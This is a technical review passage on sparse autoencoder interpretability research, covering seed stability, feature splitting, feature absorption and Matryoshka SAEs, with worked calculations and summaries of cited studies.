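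Agreement between seeds also depends on the type of SAE. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compared two seeds and described its training as robust to the choice of seed. Paulo and Belrose cite earlier results of more than 90% agreement on GPT-2, from smaller SAEs with an L1 penalty, and they also found higher agreement when they used that penalty themselves.

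Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, examined this on a larger scale. In their main experiment they trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent, they counted how many of the other SAEs had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of them and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. They then compared types of SAE:

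| Type of SAE | Average L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

Variance explained is the share of the activations' variation that the reconstructions capture. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent and sets any activation below it to zero. These percentages are not directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, who also required the encoder directions to match and studied different models.

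The SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed most but reconstructed the activations worst. Conjecture's SAEs also used an L1 penalty, so the low agreement in 2022 was probably due partly to short training or very large dictionaries. But more training does not completely solve the problem. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on up to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%.

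High agreement is some evidence that an SAE has found real structure. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable, although many still scored high for interpretability. But agreement alone does not make a dictionary correct, because researchers can increase it by restricting the SAE, for example by putting the latents in a fixed order of priority, and two runs with the same restriction may make the same mistakes. Latents whose directions match may also have different effects on the model's output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), a study of a vision model, recommends testing for this separately.

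Each unstable latent had little effect on the reconstructions or on the language model's predictions. These latents tended to fire on rare, superficial patterns such as fragments of words. Their individual directions changed from one SAE to the next, but together they occupied much the same part of the activation space, so the SAEs seemed to divide the same region in different ways.

Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this on synthetic data. They made 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed. The latents for the other 20 reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time and matched the true directions poorly. The researchers do not claim that every unstable latent in a language model arises this way.

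This experiment had a true number of features, but the SAEs still did not settle on one dictionary. Hillar and Sommer's proof does not cover this case, because it requires that different small sets of features never produce the same activation. In a plane, many different pairs of directions can add up to the same point. Conjecture's 512 random directions in 256 dimensions were almost certain not to crowd together like this, so its synthetic data could not have exposed the weakness in the premise.

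## Feature splitting in larger dictionaries

Conjecture's researchers expected latents beyond the number of features in their synthetic data to die or duplicate others, because there were no more features to represent. Bricken and colleagues enlarged their dictionaries for a language model and found that many of the additional latents had clear meanings, which were narrower versions of meanings already in a smaller dictionary. They called this feature splitting.

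### Splitting in a one-layer transformer

"Towards Monosemanticity" studied a one-layer language model with 512 neurons in its MLP. In one example, a dictionary of 512 latents had a single latent for base64, a format that writes arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. That latent seemed to fire on every token of such strings. A dictionary of 4,096 latents had three for base64, and one of 16,384 had many more.

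Of the three latents, one fired mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. They predicted much the same next tokens, except that the digit latent predicted further digits less strongly. This makes sense because the model's tokeniser would have joined two adjacent digits into one token. The third latent followed no obvious rule at first. It responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", the base64 form of six spaces, which helped the researchers work out that it fired on base64 strings that encode ordinary text, a distinction nobody had thought to look for.

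Other splits were harder to accept as discoveries. One of the larger dictionaries had more than a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different context.

As dictionaries grew, latents at one size both split and merged to form the latents at the next. The smallest dictionary had three latents for tokens in technical writing. To see how these changed with size, the researchers compared how strongly latents from different dictionaries fired on the same tokens, and linked the pairs that were similar enough. The links did not form a tree, which they would have if each broad latent had only split.

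The narrower latents also had narrower effects on the model's predictions. A latent for "the" in mathematical prose made words such as "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem" more likely to come next. In a larger dictionary, a latent for "the" in machine learning text did the same for "dataset" and "classifier".

### Clusters of similar features

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of true features, which an SAE would return if its dictionary were large enough. They proposed that many of these features lie in tight clusters. A small dictionary has too few latents to separate them, so one latent covers a whole cluster, while a larger dictionary splits the cluster across several latents. If they are right, a small dictionary is a low-resolution summary of the features, and the exact number of latents matters less than researchers had assumed.

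The clusters would arise because similar features have similar effects on the output. A model may have several features for full stops in different contexts. All of them should predict a space and a capital letter, so they should push the neurons in similar directions.

Conjecture's data contained nothing like this, because its random directions were too far apart for one latent to approximate two features. If two features are 20° apart, a latent halfway between them has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with each.

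Elhage and colleagues correlated which features were present but not how strong they were. Their network only had to reconstruct its input, so its features had no other effects that they could have in common. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that this theory was "missing an important dimension of the problem". Based on the theory, they had pictured features repelling one another and spreading out evenly, but the latents they found were clumped.

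### Combinations of simpler features

Demian Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, offered a different explanation. The language model may have one feature for the word "the" and others for mathematical prose and for physics writing, with nearly orthogonal directions. "The" in mathematics would then be a combination of two features, and the SAE would give it its own latent because that reduces the sparsity penalty. A larger dictionary has room for more combinations, such as "the" in topology or abstract algebra. These latents would all contain the direction for "the", so they would also form clusters.

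The reduction in the penalty is easy to calculate. If two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both active at strength 1, the activation is (1, 1).

- With a latent for each feature, both latents have an activation of 1. L0 is 2 and L1 is 2.
- With one latent for the combination, the decoder direction must have length 1, so it is (0.71, 0.71). The latent's activation is the length of (1, 1), which is √2, or about 1.41. L0 is 1 and L1 is 1.41.

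Both reconstructions are exact, so the combined latent lowers the loss by 0.59λ each time the two features occur together. For k orthogonal features of strength 1, combining them reduces the L1 norm from k to √k. Limiting L0 directly would also favor combined latents, because one latent replaces several.

The saving only materialises if the individual latents stay silent when both features are present. If every feature is either absent or at strength 1, and x₁ and x₂ are the two entries of the activation, an encoder can manage this as follows:

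feature 1 alone: ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

feature 2 alone: ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

both: √2 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

For the input (1, 1), these give 0, 0 and 1.41. But the encoder relies on the features having fixed strengths. If both features are active at strength 0.5, all three latents output 0 and the SAE reconstructs none of the input.

A combined latent also takes up a place in the dictionary. Till pointed out that if two features often occur together and another is rare, an SAE with three latents may do best with one latent for each common feature, one for their combination and none for the rare feature. In that case, splitting would leave some features without a latent as well as giving others extra ones.

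This effect was unlikely to appear in Conjecture's data. Suppose an SAE with exactly 512 latents and a λ of 0.05 gave up its latent for the rarest feature and used it to combine the two most common ones. The two common features are each active in about 5% of samples, so they occur together in about 0.25%. Because their strengths vary independently, the combined latent would lower the loss by at most about 0.010 each time they did. The rarest feature is active in only 0.03% of samples, but losing its latent would raise the loss by about 0.31 each time. Averaged over all samples, the increase would be almost four times the reduction. If the two common features had always occurred together, the reduction could have been about five times the increase.

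In dictionaries with thousands of spare latents, combinations would have cost nothing to include, and the MMCS could not have revealed them.

Bricken and colleagues had considered this possibility and accepted that their L1 penalty might push too far towards sparsity. They still thought that the language model probably had some features for specific combinations. If it represented "the" and physics as separate features, the effects of the two features on the next-word scores would add up, and the model might need sharper predictions than that sum allows.

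Till proposed penalizing non-orthogonal decoder directions to discourage combinations. If the true features are nearly orthogonal, the penalty should barely worsen the reconstructions. A reader tried it on a one-layer model with 8,192 latents, and a reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828 at a similar L0. This is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the latents were simpler.

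### A test with two pairs of features

In March 2024, three weeks after Till's post, another group tested the argument on synthetic data. Their data had four features in two pairs, say two colours and two shapes, and every sample contained one colour and one shape. They trained a small network of the kind Elhage and colleagues had studied to store the features in two dimensions. The network placed the colours at opposite ends of one axis and the shapes at opposite ends of the other. They then trained SAEs on the network's activations.

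The SAEs mostly learned diagonal directions, each combining a colour and a shape. This happened when the two features in a sample always had equal strengths, and even more cleanly when their strengths were independent. Till's penalty did not help, which is unsurprising because the four diagonals are at right angles or opposite to one another, just as the four intended directions are.

Readers objected that the data did not single out the intended directions. When the strengths are equal, every activation lies on one of the diagonals, so the diagonals describe the data better than the axes do. One of the researchers agreed that the dataset's features were not the ones they had meant to include.

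The objection is less decisive for independent strengths, where the activations fill a square. A point's two coordinates are then independent only along the intended axes, so the data contain some evidence of those axes. But an SAE's loss penalizes high L1, not dependence between coordinates. Over a square that extends from −1 to 1 in each direction, the average L1 is 1.00 with the intended directions and 0.94 with the diagonals. An SAE that learns the diagonals therefore does well on its training objective without finding the directions the researchers intended.

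In a further variant, 75% of samples contained only one feature. More of the SAEs found the intended directions, but not reliably. The intended directions have a lower calculated L1 in this variant, averaging 0.63 compared with 0.77 for the diagonals, so the remaining failures seem to come from training that did not reach the best solution. Till noticed signs of the same problem in the equal-strength experiment and suspected that having so few dimensions made it easier for training to get stuck.

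One reader recalled that Conjecture's SAEs had recovered their features in a much larger space. The researchers replied that Conjecture had averaged its scores over all features, which could hide a failure on a few strongly correlated ones.

### Features that form curves and surfaces

Both explanations assume that the language model has a definite list of features, each with its own direction. Bricken and colleagues also raised the possibility of feature manifolds, features whose values form a curve or surface. The days of the week, for example, can lie around a circle. No finite list of directions is the uniquely correct description of a circle, and they suggested this might be why splitting continued.

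Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points around a circle. Larger dictionaries divided the circle into shorter arcs, which lowered the loss slightly, and the loss levelled off only after dozens of latents.

SAEs split features for the same reason they learn combined latents, which is to lower the L1 penalty. Suppose points lie on a circle of radius 1 and an SAE reconstructs each one exactly from the two nearest of n evenly spaced latents. The average L1 is then (n/π) × tan(π/n), which is 1.27 for 4 latents, 1.05 for 8 and 1.01 for 24. As n grows, it approaches 1, the value for a point with its own latent.

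These small gains could matter in a large dictionary, because an SAE might use its latents on common manifolds rather than rare features. Michaud and colleagues modelled this as an allocation problem. They assumed that the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and that the loss on a feature with n latents is proportional to 1/n^β. A large α means frequency falls quickly as i increases, and a small β means the loss on a feature keeps falling slowly as it gets more latents.

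If α is smaller than β, the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary's size. If β is smaller than α, the share of latents that find a new feature shrinks towards zero. In one simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold and the rest were single directions, an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

But this depends on every point being equally far from the centre. When Michaud and colleagues let the distance vary between 0.5 and 2, as it would if a feature could be weak or strong, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. They considered this setting more realistic. The result is probably the best reason to doubt that manifolds absorb latents without limit.

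An exchange under Till's post suggests why. A reader mentioned the trivial dictionary with one latent for every data point. Till replied that a one-layer encoder could not stop neighbouring latents from firing unless all inputs had equal magnitude. A threshold high enough to stop a latent from firing on a strong input in a neighbouring direction would also stop it from firing on a weak input in its own direction.

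### What the explanations predict

The three accounts differ in what should happen as researchers enlarge a dictionary.

| Explanation | Effect of a larger dictionary | Where splitting ends |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters of true features | Latents become more specific and closer to the true features | When every true feature has a latent |
| Combinations of simpler features | More latents represent combinations, while rare features may stay missing | When further combinations are too rare or save too little, perhaps far beyond the number of features |
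| Feature manifolds | Latents cover shorter stretches of each curve or smaller patches of each surface | Early if strengths vary widely, very late if they do not |

Researchers have not found a dictionary size at which features stop splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) compared eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents. The reconstruction error was still falling at the last doubling, from 1.21 to 1.14. This doesn't decide between the explanations, because there could be more true features than latents in the largest dictionary.

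### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues developed a method called stitching to find out what the extra latents do. They added a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured how the reconstruction error changed. If the error fell, the latent supplied information that the smaller SAE had missed. If it rose, the latent duplicated information that the smaller SAE already represented, and the researchers could instead swap it with its counterparts in the smaller dictionary. Testing every exchange would have taken too long, so for GPT-2 they treated a latent as new if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7.

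Both types were common. In the dictionary of 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in the dictionary of 768. One of these fired on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE reconstructed activations noticeably worse when this latent was active, so it was missing information. Enlarging a dictionary therefore captures new information as well as splitting existing latents.

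Some latents that had a match were close to several latents in the smaller dictionary. This fits the merging that Bricken and colleagues saw, and would be expected if these latents were combinations.

### Decomposing latents with a second autoencoder

To test for combinations more directly, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The first had 49,152 latents. The second had only 2,304 and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. Many of the resulting decompositions made sense:

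- A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E.
- A latent for rugby broke down into parts for sports, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R.
- A latent for the Android operating system broke down into parts for mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

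Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each part with its closest match from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the reconstructions became only slightly worse.

This is good evidence that many latents in large dictionaries have simpler parts, and it favours Till's explanation, but it does not rule out clusters. If several true features push the output in a similar direction, their directions share a component, and a small second dictionary should find that component whether or not the language model uses it as a separate feature. The second SAE also explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The rest could be error or what makes each latent a distinct feature.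 To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to check whether the model's response to "the" in physics differs from the sum of its responses to "the" and to physics.

### Evidence for manifolds in language models

If many latents divided up a single curve, neighbouring latents would have almost identical decoder directions. Michaud and colleagues looked for this in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, and found few such latents. Some SAEs had 10 to 100 latents whose similarity with their nearest neighbour exceeded 0.97, but in the SAE they examined closely, those neighbours were dead. So these SAEs do not seem to use many latents to divide up single curves, though the researchers left open whether manifolds distort large dictionaries in milder ways.

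The manifolds appear to be real. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found smooth curved arrangements of days, colours, ages and temperatures in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved an activation gradually from one day towards the next, the model's predictions also changed gradually.

An SAE can represent such a shape cleanly in two ways. A few latents can span the space that contains it and all be active everywhere on it, or many latents can each cover one patch. Bhalla and colleagues found that real SAEs mix the two, splitting some parts of a shape more finely than necessary and covering other parts several times over. In synthetic tests with 512 latents, the outcome depended on how many latents could be active at once, so dictionary size alone does not determine the amount of splitting. A limit of about four gave the best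 results, while higher limits produced redundant latents.

### Splitting as a result of the training objective

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) analyses which dictionaries can minimise an SAE's loss, without assuming anything about how the data arose. To keep the problem tractable, it allows any non-negative latent activations, so it ignores the limits of a one-layer encoder.

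Suppose two features are hierarchical, with "labrador" active only when "dog" is. An optimal dictionary cannot have separate latents for them unless the latents' directions are identical. A dictionary with one latent for each breed is stable because its latents are never active together. A similar arrangement has a general "dog" latent that is inactive on labradors, which Chanin et al. (2024) call feature absorption in *A Is for Absorption*. A language model could therefore represent both "dog" and "labrador", and an SAE would still split them.

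Splitting would end when adding a latent no longer lowers the loss. Suppose the dictionary reconstructs a model activation with remaining error r, which has length ‖r‖. If a new latent points along r and has a small activation ε, the squared error falls by about 2ε‖r‖ and the L1 penalty rises by λε, so a new latent helps whenever some remaining error is longer than λ/2. With enough latents, the optimal dictionary has one for each ray along which the data lie, except for data so close to the bias that ignoring them gives a lower loss. If the data lie on only a few rays, splitting ends quickly. When Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on data in the shape of a cross, only four were ever active, but language model activations are much more varied than those data.

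A low loss is also poor evidence that the latents in a large dictionary are meaningful. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a dataset on which 1,000 randomly constructed latents achieve a lower training loss than the best possible pair of latents.

To test whether real SAEs follow these rules, Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of latents from an SAE trained on GPT-2 and found none that broke the rule for pairs. The same SAE did break the rule on French text and on code. One latent fired on French loanwords in the English training text. On French text it fired widely, including every time a latent for words like "as" and "like" fired, so the second latent's activity implied the first's. The language model was the same in both cases, which suggests that how a dictionary divides features depends partly on its training text.

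## Feature absorption

Feature splitting often leaves latents that a researcher can still recognise. In one SAE, a latent for words starting with L had split into two, one for capital L and one for lowercase l, which together detected the same words. Chanin et al. found a form of splitting that is harder to notice, which they called feature absorption. A latent appears to detect a general property, such as starting with S, but does not fire on a few words that clearly have it. A narrower latent fires on those words instead, and its decoder direction includes some of the direction for the general property.

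### First letters as a test

Researchers can only tell whether a latent misses cases if they know which cases should activate it. Chanin et al. chose a property that is easy to check, the first letter of a word. They gave Google's Gemma 2 2B solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and then had it name the first letter of a new word, which it does well. They recorded the model's activation at the new word.

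For each letter, they trained a linear probe to detect words that start with it. A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries and outputs yes if the total is high enough. The weights form a direction, which is also an estimate of how the model represents a feature such as "starts with S". They trained the probes on 80% of the words and tested them on the other 20%. Then they looked for the latent whose encoder direction was closest to each probe's, and usually one or two latents were clearly closer than the rest.

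None of the SAEs matched the probes. At a low L0, the latents seldom fired on wrong words but missed many right ones, while at a high L0 they missed fewer right words but fired on wrong ones more often. The best L0 differed between letters, but on average it was about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half.

Unlike an SAE, a probe learns from the correct answers, which gives it an advantage here. A probe can also show only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Chanin et al. therefore examined individual failures more closely.

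### The latent that missed "short"

One of the Gemma Scope SAEs, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, had a latent that detected words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81. This latent did not fire on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. A latent that responds to variants of the word, such as "short" and "SHORT", fired instead.

Chanin et al. used ablation to see which latents mattered for the model's answer. They set a latent's activation to zero and measured the change in a metric, the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back to its output, so that inserting the SAE did not itself affect the answer.

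Ablating the "short" latent lowered this measure by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect as large as 0.5. When Chanin et al. removed the probe's direction from the latent's decoder direction and repeated the ablation, the effect disappeared. So the model's answer depended on the part of the latent that pointed towards "starts with S", not on its other content.

The latent's cosine similarity with the probe was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main S latent's. But this latent fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

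Someone who looked only at texts on which the main latent fires would not notice absorption. For spelling, the cases the latent misses are easy to look up, but a researcher who relied on a latent to detect deception might have no list of known cases to check it against.

Chanin et al. also tried to change the model's answers by switching off the latent for a word's true first letter and switching on the latent for another letter. This worked completely on some words and had no effect on others. Absorption is a plausible explanation, because switching off the true letter's latent does nothing on a word where it was already inactive.

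### Measuring absorption by ablation

To measure how common absorption is, Chanin et al. used the following procedure for each letter:

1. They found the latents that together detected the letter, starting with the best one and adding another whenever it raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. This kept ordinary splits, such as capital and lowercase L, from counting as absorption.
2. They collected the words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of these latents fired.
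3. They estimated the effect of ablating each of the other latents on those words.
4. They counted a word as absorbed if one latent had an effect at least 1.0 larger than any other, and that latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly. Chanin et al. picked the thresholds by inspecting examples, but reported that a wide range of values gave similar results. For the lead over the next latent, any value from 0.5 to 3.0 would have worked.

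They applied the procedure to the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. They also trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on two other small language models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and TopK SAEs on the Llama model. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested and was more common in larger dictionaries and at lower L0. It differed greatly between letters but showed no obvious trend across layers.

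The method works only in the first 18 of Gemma's 26 layers. After that, the model has already copied the first letter from the word to the end of the prompt, so ablating latents at the word has little effect. The method also undercounts absorption, because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the main latent still fires weakly.

### Why absorption lowers the loss

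Let p be the direction of a parent feature, such as "starts with S", and c the direction of a child feature, such as "short", where p and c are orthogonal unit vectors. The child never occurs without the parent, so if each has strength 1 when present, the only nonzero inputs are p and p + c.

The dictionary a researcher would hope for has the directions p and c. An absorbing dictionary has p and (p + c)/√2, with these encoders for an activation x:

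parent latent: ReLU((p − c) · x)

absorbing latent: ReLU(√2 c · x)

| Input | Parent latent | Absorbing latent | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | 0 | p |
| p + c | 0 | 1.41 | p + c |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly, but on p + c the absorbing one uses one active latent instead of two, which lowers the L1 from 2 to 1.41. A combined latent gives the same reduction for features that merely tend to occur together, though covering every case then takes three latents because those features also occur separately. When one feature implies the other, the child never occurs alone and needs no latent of its own, so absorption requires no extra latents.

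If the child could occur without the parent, the scheme would fail. To reconstruct c from these two directions, an SAE would have to take √2 times the absorbing direction and subtract p, but latent activations cannot be negative. The closest it can get is (p + c)/2, by activating the absorbing latent at 0.71. This reconstruction contains half of the child and half of the absent parent, and its squared error is 0.5.

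Chanin et al. also proved that training has a smooth path towards absorption. They varied the extent of absorption, δ, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), setting the parent's encoder to p − δc and the child's decoder to c + δp. The reconstruction is exact for every δ. On p + c, the parent latent's activation is 1 − δ and the child latent's is 1, so the L1 norm of the activations is 2 − δ, which falls steadily as absorption increases.

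The proof lets the decoder direction grow longer as δ increases, which makes the saving too large for an SAE whose decoder directions all have length 1. With that constraint, the L1 is

1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)

This falls from 2 to 1.41 instead of to 1, but it still falls at every step, so the conclusion holds, at least for dictionaries of this form.

### A test with four features

In a companion post, *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, the same group tested this on synthetic data. They placed four features at right angles in 50 dimensions, so there was no superposition, and trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million samples. One feature fired in 25% of samples and the other three in 5% each. When they fired independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly.

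The researchers then changed one thing. The second feature could now occur only when the first did, though it was still active in 5% of samples. The SAE learned the absorbing solution for this pair and still recovered the other two features. They went on to vary the parent's strength, and to let the child sometimes occur alone:

| Data and penalty | Input | Parent latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
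| Child only with parent | Parent | 0.99 | 0 |
| | Both | 0 | 1.42 |
| Parent's strength varies | Both, at strength 1 | 0.20 | 1.37 |
| | Both, parent at 0.75 | 0 | 1.37 |
| Child alone 5% of the time | Both | 0.61 | 1.07 |
| | Child | 0 | 0.93 |
| The same, with four times the L1 penalty | Both | 0 | 1.40 |
| | Child | 0 | 0.70 |

When the parent feature varied in strength, the researchers saw what they called partial absorption. The child latent supplies the two features in a fixed proportion, so the parent latent fires weakly to make up any shortfall in the parent feature, and stops firing when that feature is weak.

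The last four rows show that absorption does not require a strict implication. If the child rarely appears without the parent, absorption causes error on only a few samples, and with a high enough L1 coefficient, the reduction in the L1 penalty outweighs that error. The researchers were puzzled that in this case the child's encoder also contained some of the parent's direction. The calculation above suggests that this happens because the best activation for the child's latent is 1.41 when the parent is present and 0.71 when it is absent, so the encoder has to be sensitive to the parent.

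Absorption also appeared without an L1 penalty. Chanin et al. trained a BatchTopK SAE, which keeps the largest latent activations across a whole batch, so the number per sample can vary around a fixed average. They set this average to two. Their data had 12 features, including one parent and one child. The test somewhat favored absorption because an average of 2.14 features were active per sample. Using one latent per feature would therefore have exceeded two, while absorption reduced the average number of active latents to 1.90.

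Later work with synthetic data has generally found the same pattern. According to *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), ordinary SAEs recover the features in favourable conditions but fail through absorption and splitting when the features form a hierarchy.

### Why the tests of 2022 did not show it

Four features were enough to produce absorption when one of them always occurred with another that could also occur without it, so researchers could have found absorption with the methods they had in 2022. But their data had no such one-way implications. Absorbing even the most common feature in Conjecture's data would have raised the loss, because that feature was absent about 95% of the time when any other feature occurred.

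The right data alone would not have been enough to reveal absorption, because absorption barely lowers the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS). The decoder direction closest to the parent feature p is p itself, with a cosine similarity of 1, and the one closest to the child feature c is (p + c)/√2, with a similarity of 0.71. The MMCS is therefore (1 + 0.71)/2, or about 0.85, even though the parent latent misses every case in which the child is present.

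In a larger dictionary the drop would be tiny. If one of 512 features were an absorbed child and the SAE had recovered the rest perfectly, the MMCS would fall by 0.0006. With 100 absorbed children, the MMCS would still be 0.94. Even a list of every feature's similarity would be misleading, because the child would have the low score and the latent that fails to fire would have a perfect one.

### Tying the encoder to the decoder

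Absorption requires the parent latent's encoder direction, p − c, to differ from its decoder direction, p. The companion post therefore tried tied weights, which force the two directions to be the same. Tied weights removed absorption in the four-feature test and also with ten features in nine dimensions, where the feature directions had to overlap, although in that second case the reconstructions were no longer exact.

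Cunningham and colleagues had already used tied weights for most of their SAEs. A reader of the post recalled that Anthropic had found separate encoder and decoder matrices better for distinguishing similar features. One of the post's authors replied that the difference between the matrices might instead be a sign of absorption.

Tying the weights did not solve the problem in practice. In a follow-up post, *Broken Latents*, the group reported that tied SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B still seemed to show absorption or something like it. On synthetic data, tied weights also failed when the SAE had fewer latents than the data had features, which is probably normal for language models.

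### Counting partial absorption

The four-feature test also showed a gap in the ablation measure, which ignores any word on which the main latent fires even slightly. In *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) revised the measure to include partial absorption and cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. They had noticed such cases while inspecting latents by hand.

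The new measure replaces ablation with a calculation of how much each latent contributes to the reconstruction along the probe's direction, as *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains. Suppose an activation extends 10 units in the "starts with S" direction, and the main S latent contributes 3 of them while the "short" latent contributes 6. The ablation measure would record no absorption because the main latent is active, but the new measure can count the word as partly absorbed.

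This also works in every layer and takes less computation. But it doesn't test whether the model uses the direction, so it gives weaker evidence about any single case. Rates from the two measures are not comparable.

Karvonen and colleagues applied their tests to more than 200 SAEs of seven types. The type with the least absorption was the Matryoshka SAE.

### Matryoshka autoencoders

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, designed an SAE that contains several dictionaries, one inside another like Russian dolls. The smallest consists of the first few latents, the next contains those and some more, and the largest contains them all. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activation by itself, so the reconstruction part of the loss is a sum:

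Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖²

Here x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents, and the sum covers all the dictionary sizes. In the main experiment, the sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

The parent and child example shows why this discourages absorption. If the smallest dictionary contains the parent latent but not the child's, and the parent latent does not fire on p + c, the dictionary reconstructs nothing and its squared error is 2. The error falls to 1 if the parent latent fires with an activation of 1. Absorption would therefore add 1 to the loss every time the child occurs, which outweighs the reduction in the L1 term unless the penalty is unusually high.

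This protection applies only if the parent and the child first appear in dictionaries of different sizes. If both are among the first 2,048 latents, every dictionary contains both, and training encourages absorption as much as before. Consistent with this, there was more absorption with three dictionaries than with five, and slightly less with ten. But with ten, the latents were harder to interpret and the reconstructions preserved less of the language model's performance.

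Bussmann and colleagues first tested Matryoshka SAEs on synthetic data with 20 features arranged in a tree, where each child could occur only with its parent. In an ordinary SAE, parent latents stopped firing when their children were active. In the Matryoshka SAE, the parent latents kept firing, and the decoder directions were close to the true feature directions.

They then studied a small language model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the latent for female words did not fire on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for Lily and Sue, and its general latent for female words still fired on both names.

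The largest test used Gemma 2 2B, with about 65,000 latents and an average L0 of 40:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The latents of Matryoshka SAEs also had less in common with one another. Bussmann and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions, as Leask and colleagues had done, and it explained 42% of the variance for a Matryoshka SAE, compared with 55% for a BatchTopK SAE. On most tests, Matryoshka SAEs improved or stayed level as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while other types of SAE often got worse.

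Matryoshka SAEs had moderate drawbacks. Training took about 50% longer with five dictionaries, and the reconstructions were slightly less accurate. When the language model ran on these reconstructions, its predictions were about as good as with competing SAEs at a high L0, but worse at a low L0. On models trained to play chess and Othello, whose features are better known, Matryoshka SAEs had no clear advantage and did somewhat worse at a high L0.

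First letters may also be a favourable test for this design. Every word has one, so latents for them are useful enough to appear in the small dictionaries. A rare parent feature with even rarer children might appear only in the largest dictionary, where nothing prevents absorption.

Bussmann and colleagues concluded that absorption comes from a short-sighted training objective and is not a fundamental limit of SAEs. Chanin et al. had warned that adjusting the dictionary size or the sparsity would not be enough to solve it. The two views are compatible because Matryoshka SAEs change the training objective. However, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that Matryoshka SAEs do not guarantee that different training runs will find the same features.

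### Missed words without absorption

A latent can miss many cases without absorption. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) measured absorption in ReLU and TopK SAEs of three sizes. Averaged over the 26 letters, the rate again rose as the dictionaries became larger and sparser. But ReLU SAEs with an L0 below about 50 had no latent that represented a given letter. The best latents for a letter fired on only 9% to 70% of its words, and no other latent had absorbed the rest.

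Chanin et al. found that first-letter latents missed many words when L0 was low. Some of those misses may have been absorption, and others may have occurred because the SAE never learned the letter. The F1 score counts both kinds of miss, while the absorption rate counts only those where a specific other latent represents the letter instead.

Most measurements of absorption still use spelling tasks. *Tree SAE* (2026), for example, evaluates a new design with the first-letter task of Chanin et al. This task is convenient because the correct answer is always known, but it does not measure how often absorption affects features that researchers care more about. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) has begun to address this by extending the test to families of related concepts in GPT-2.

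### Other meanings of "absorption"

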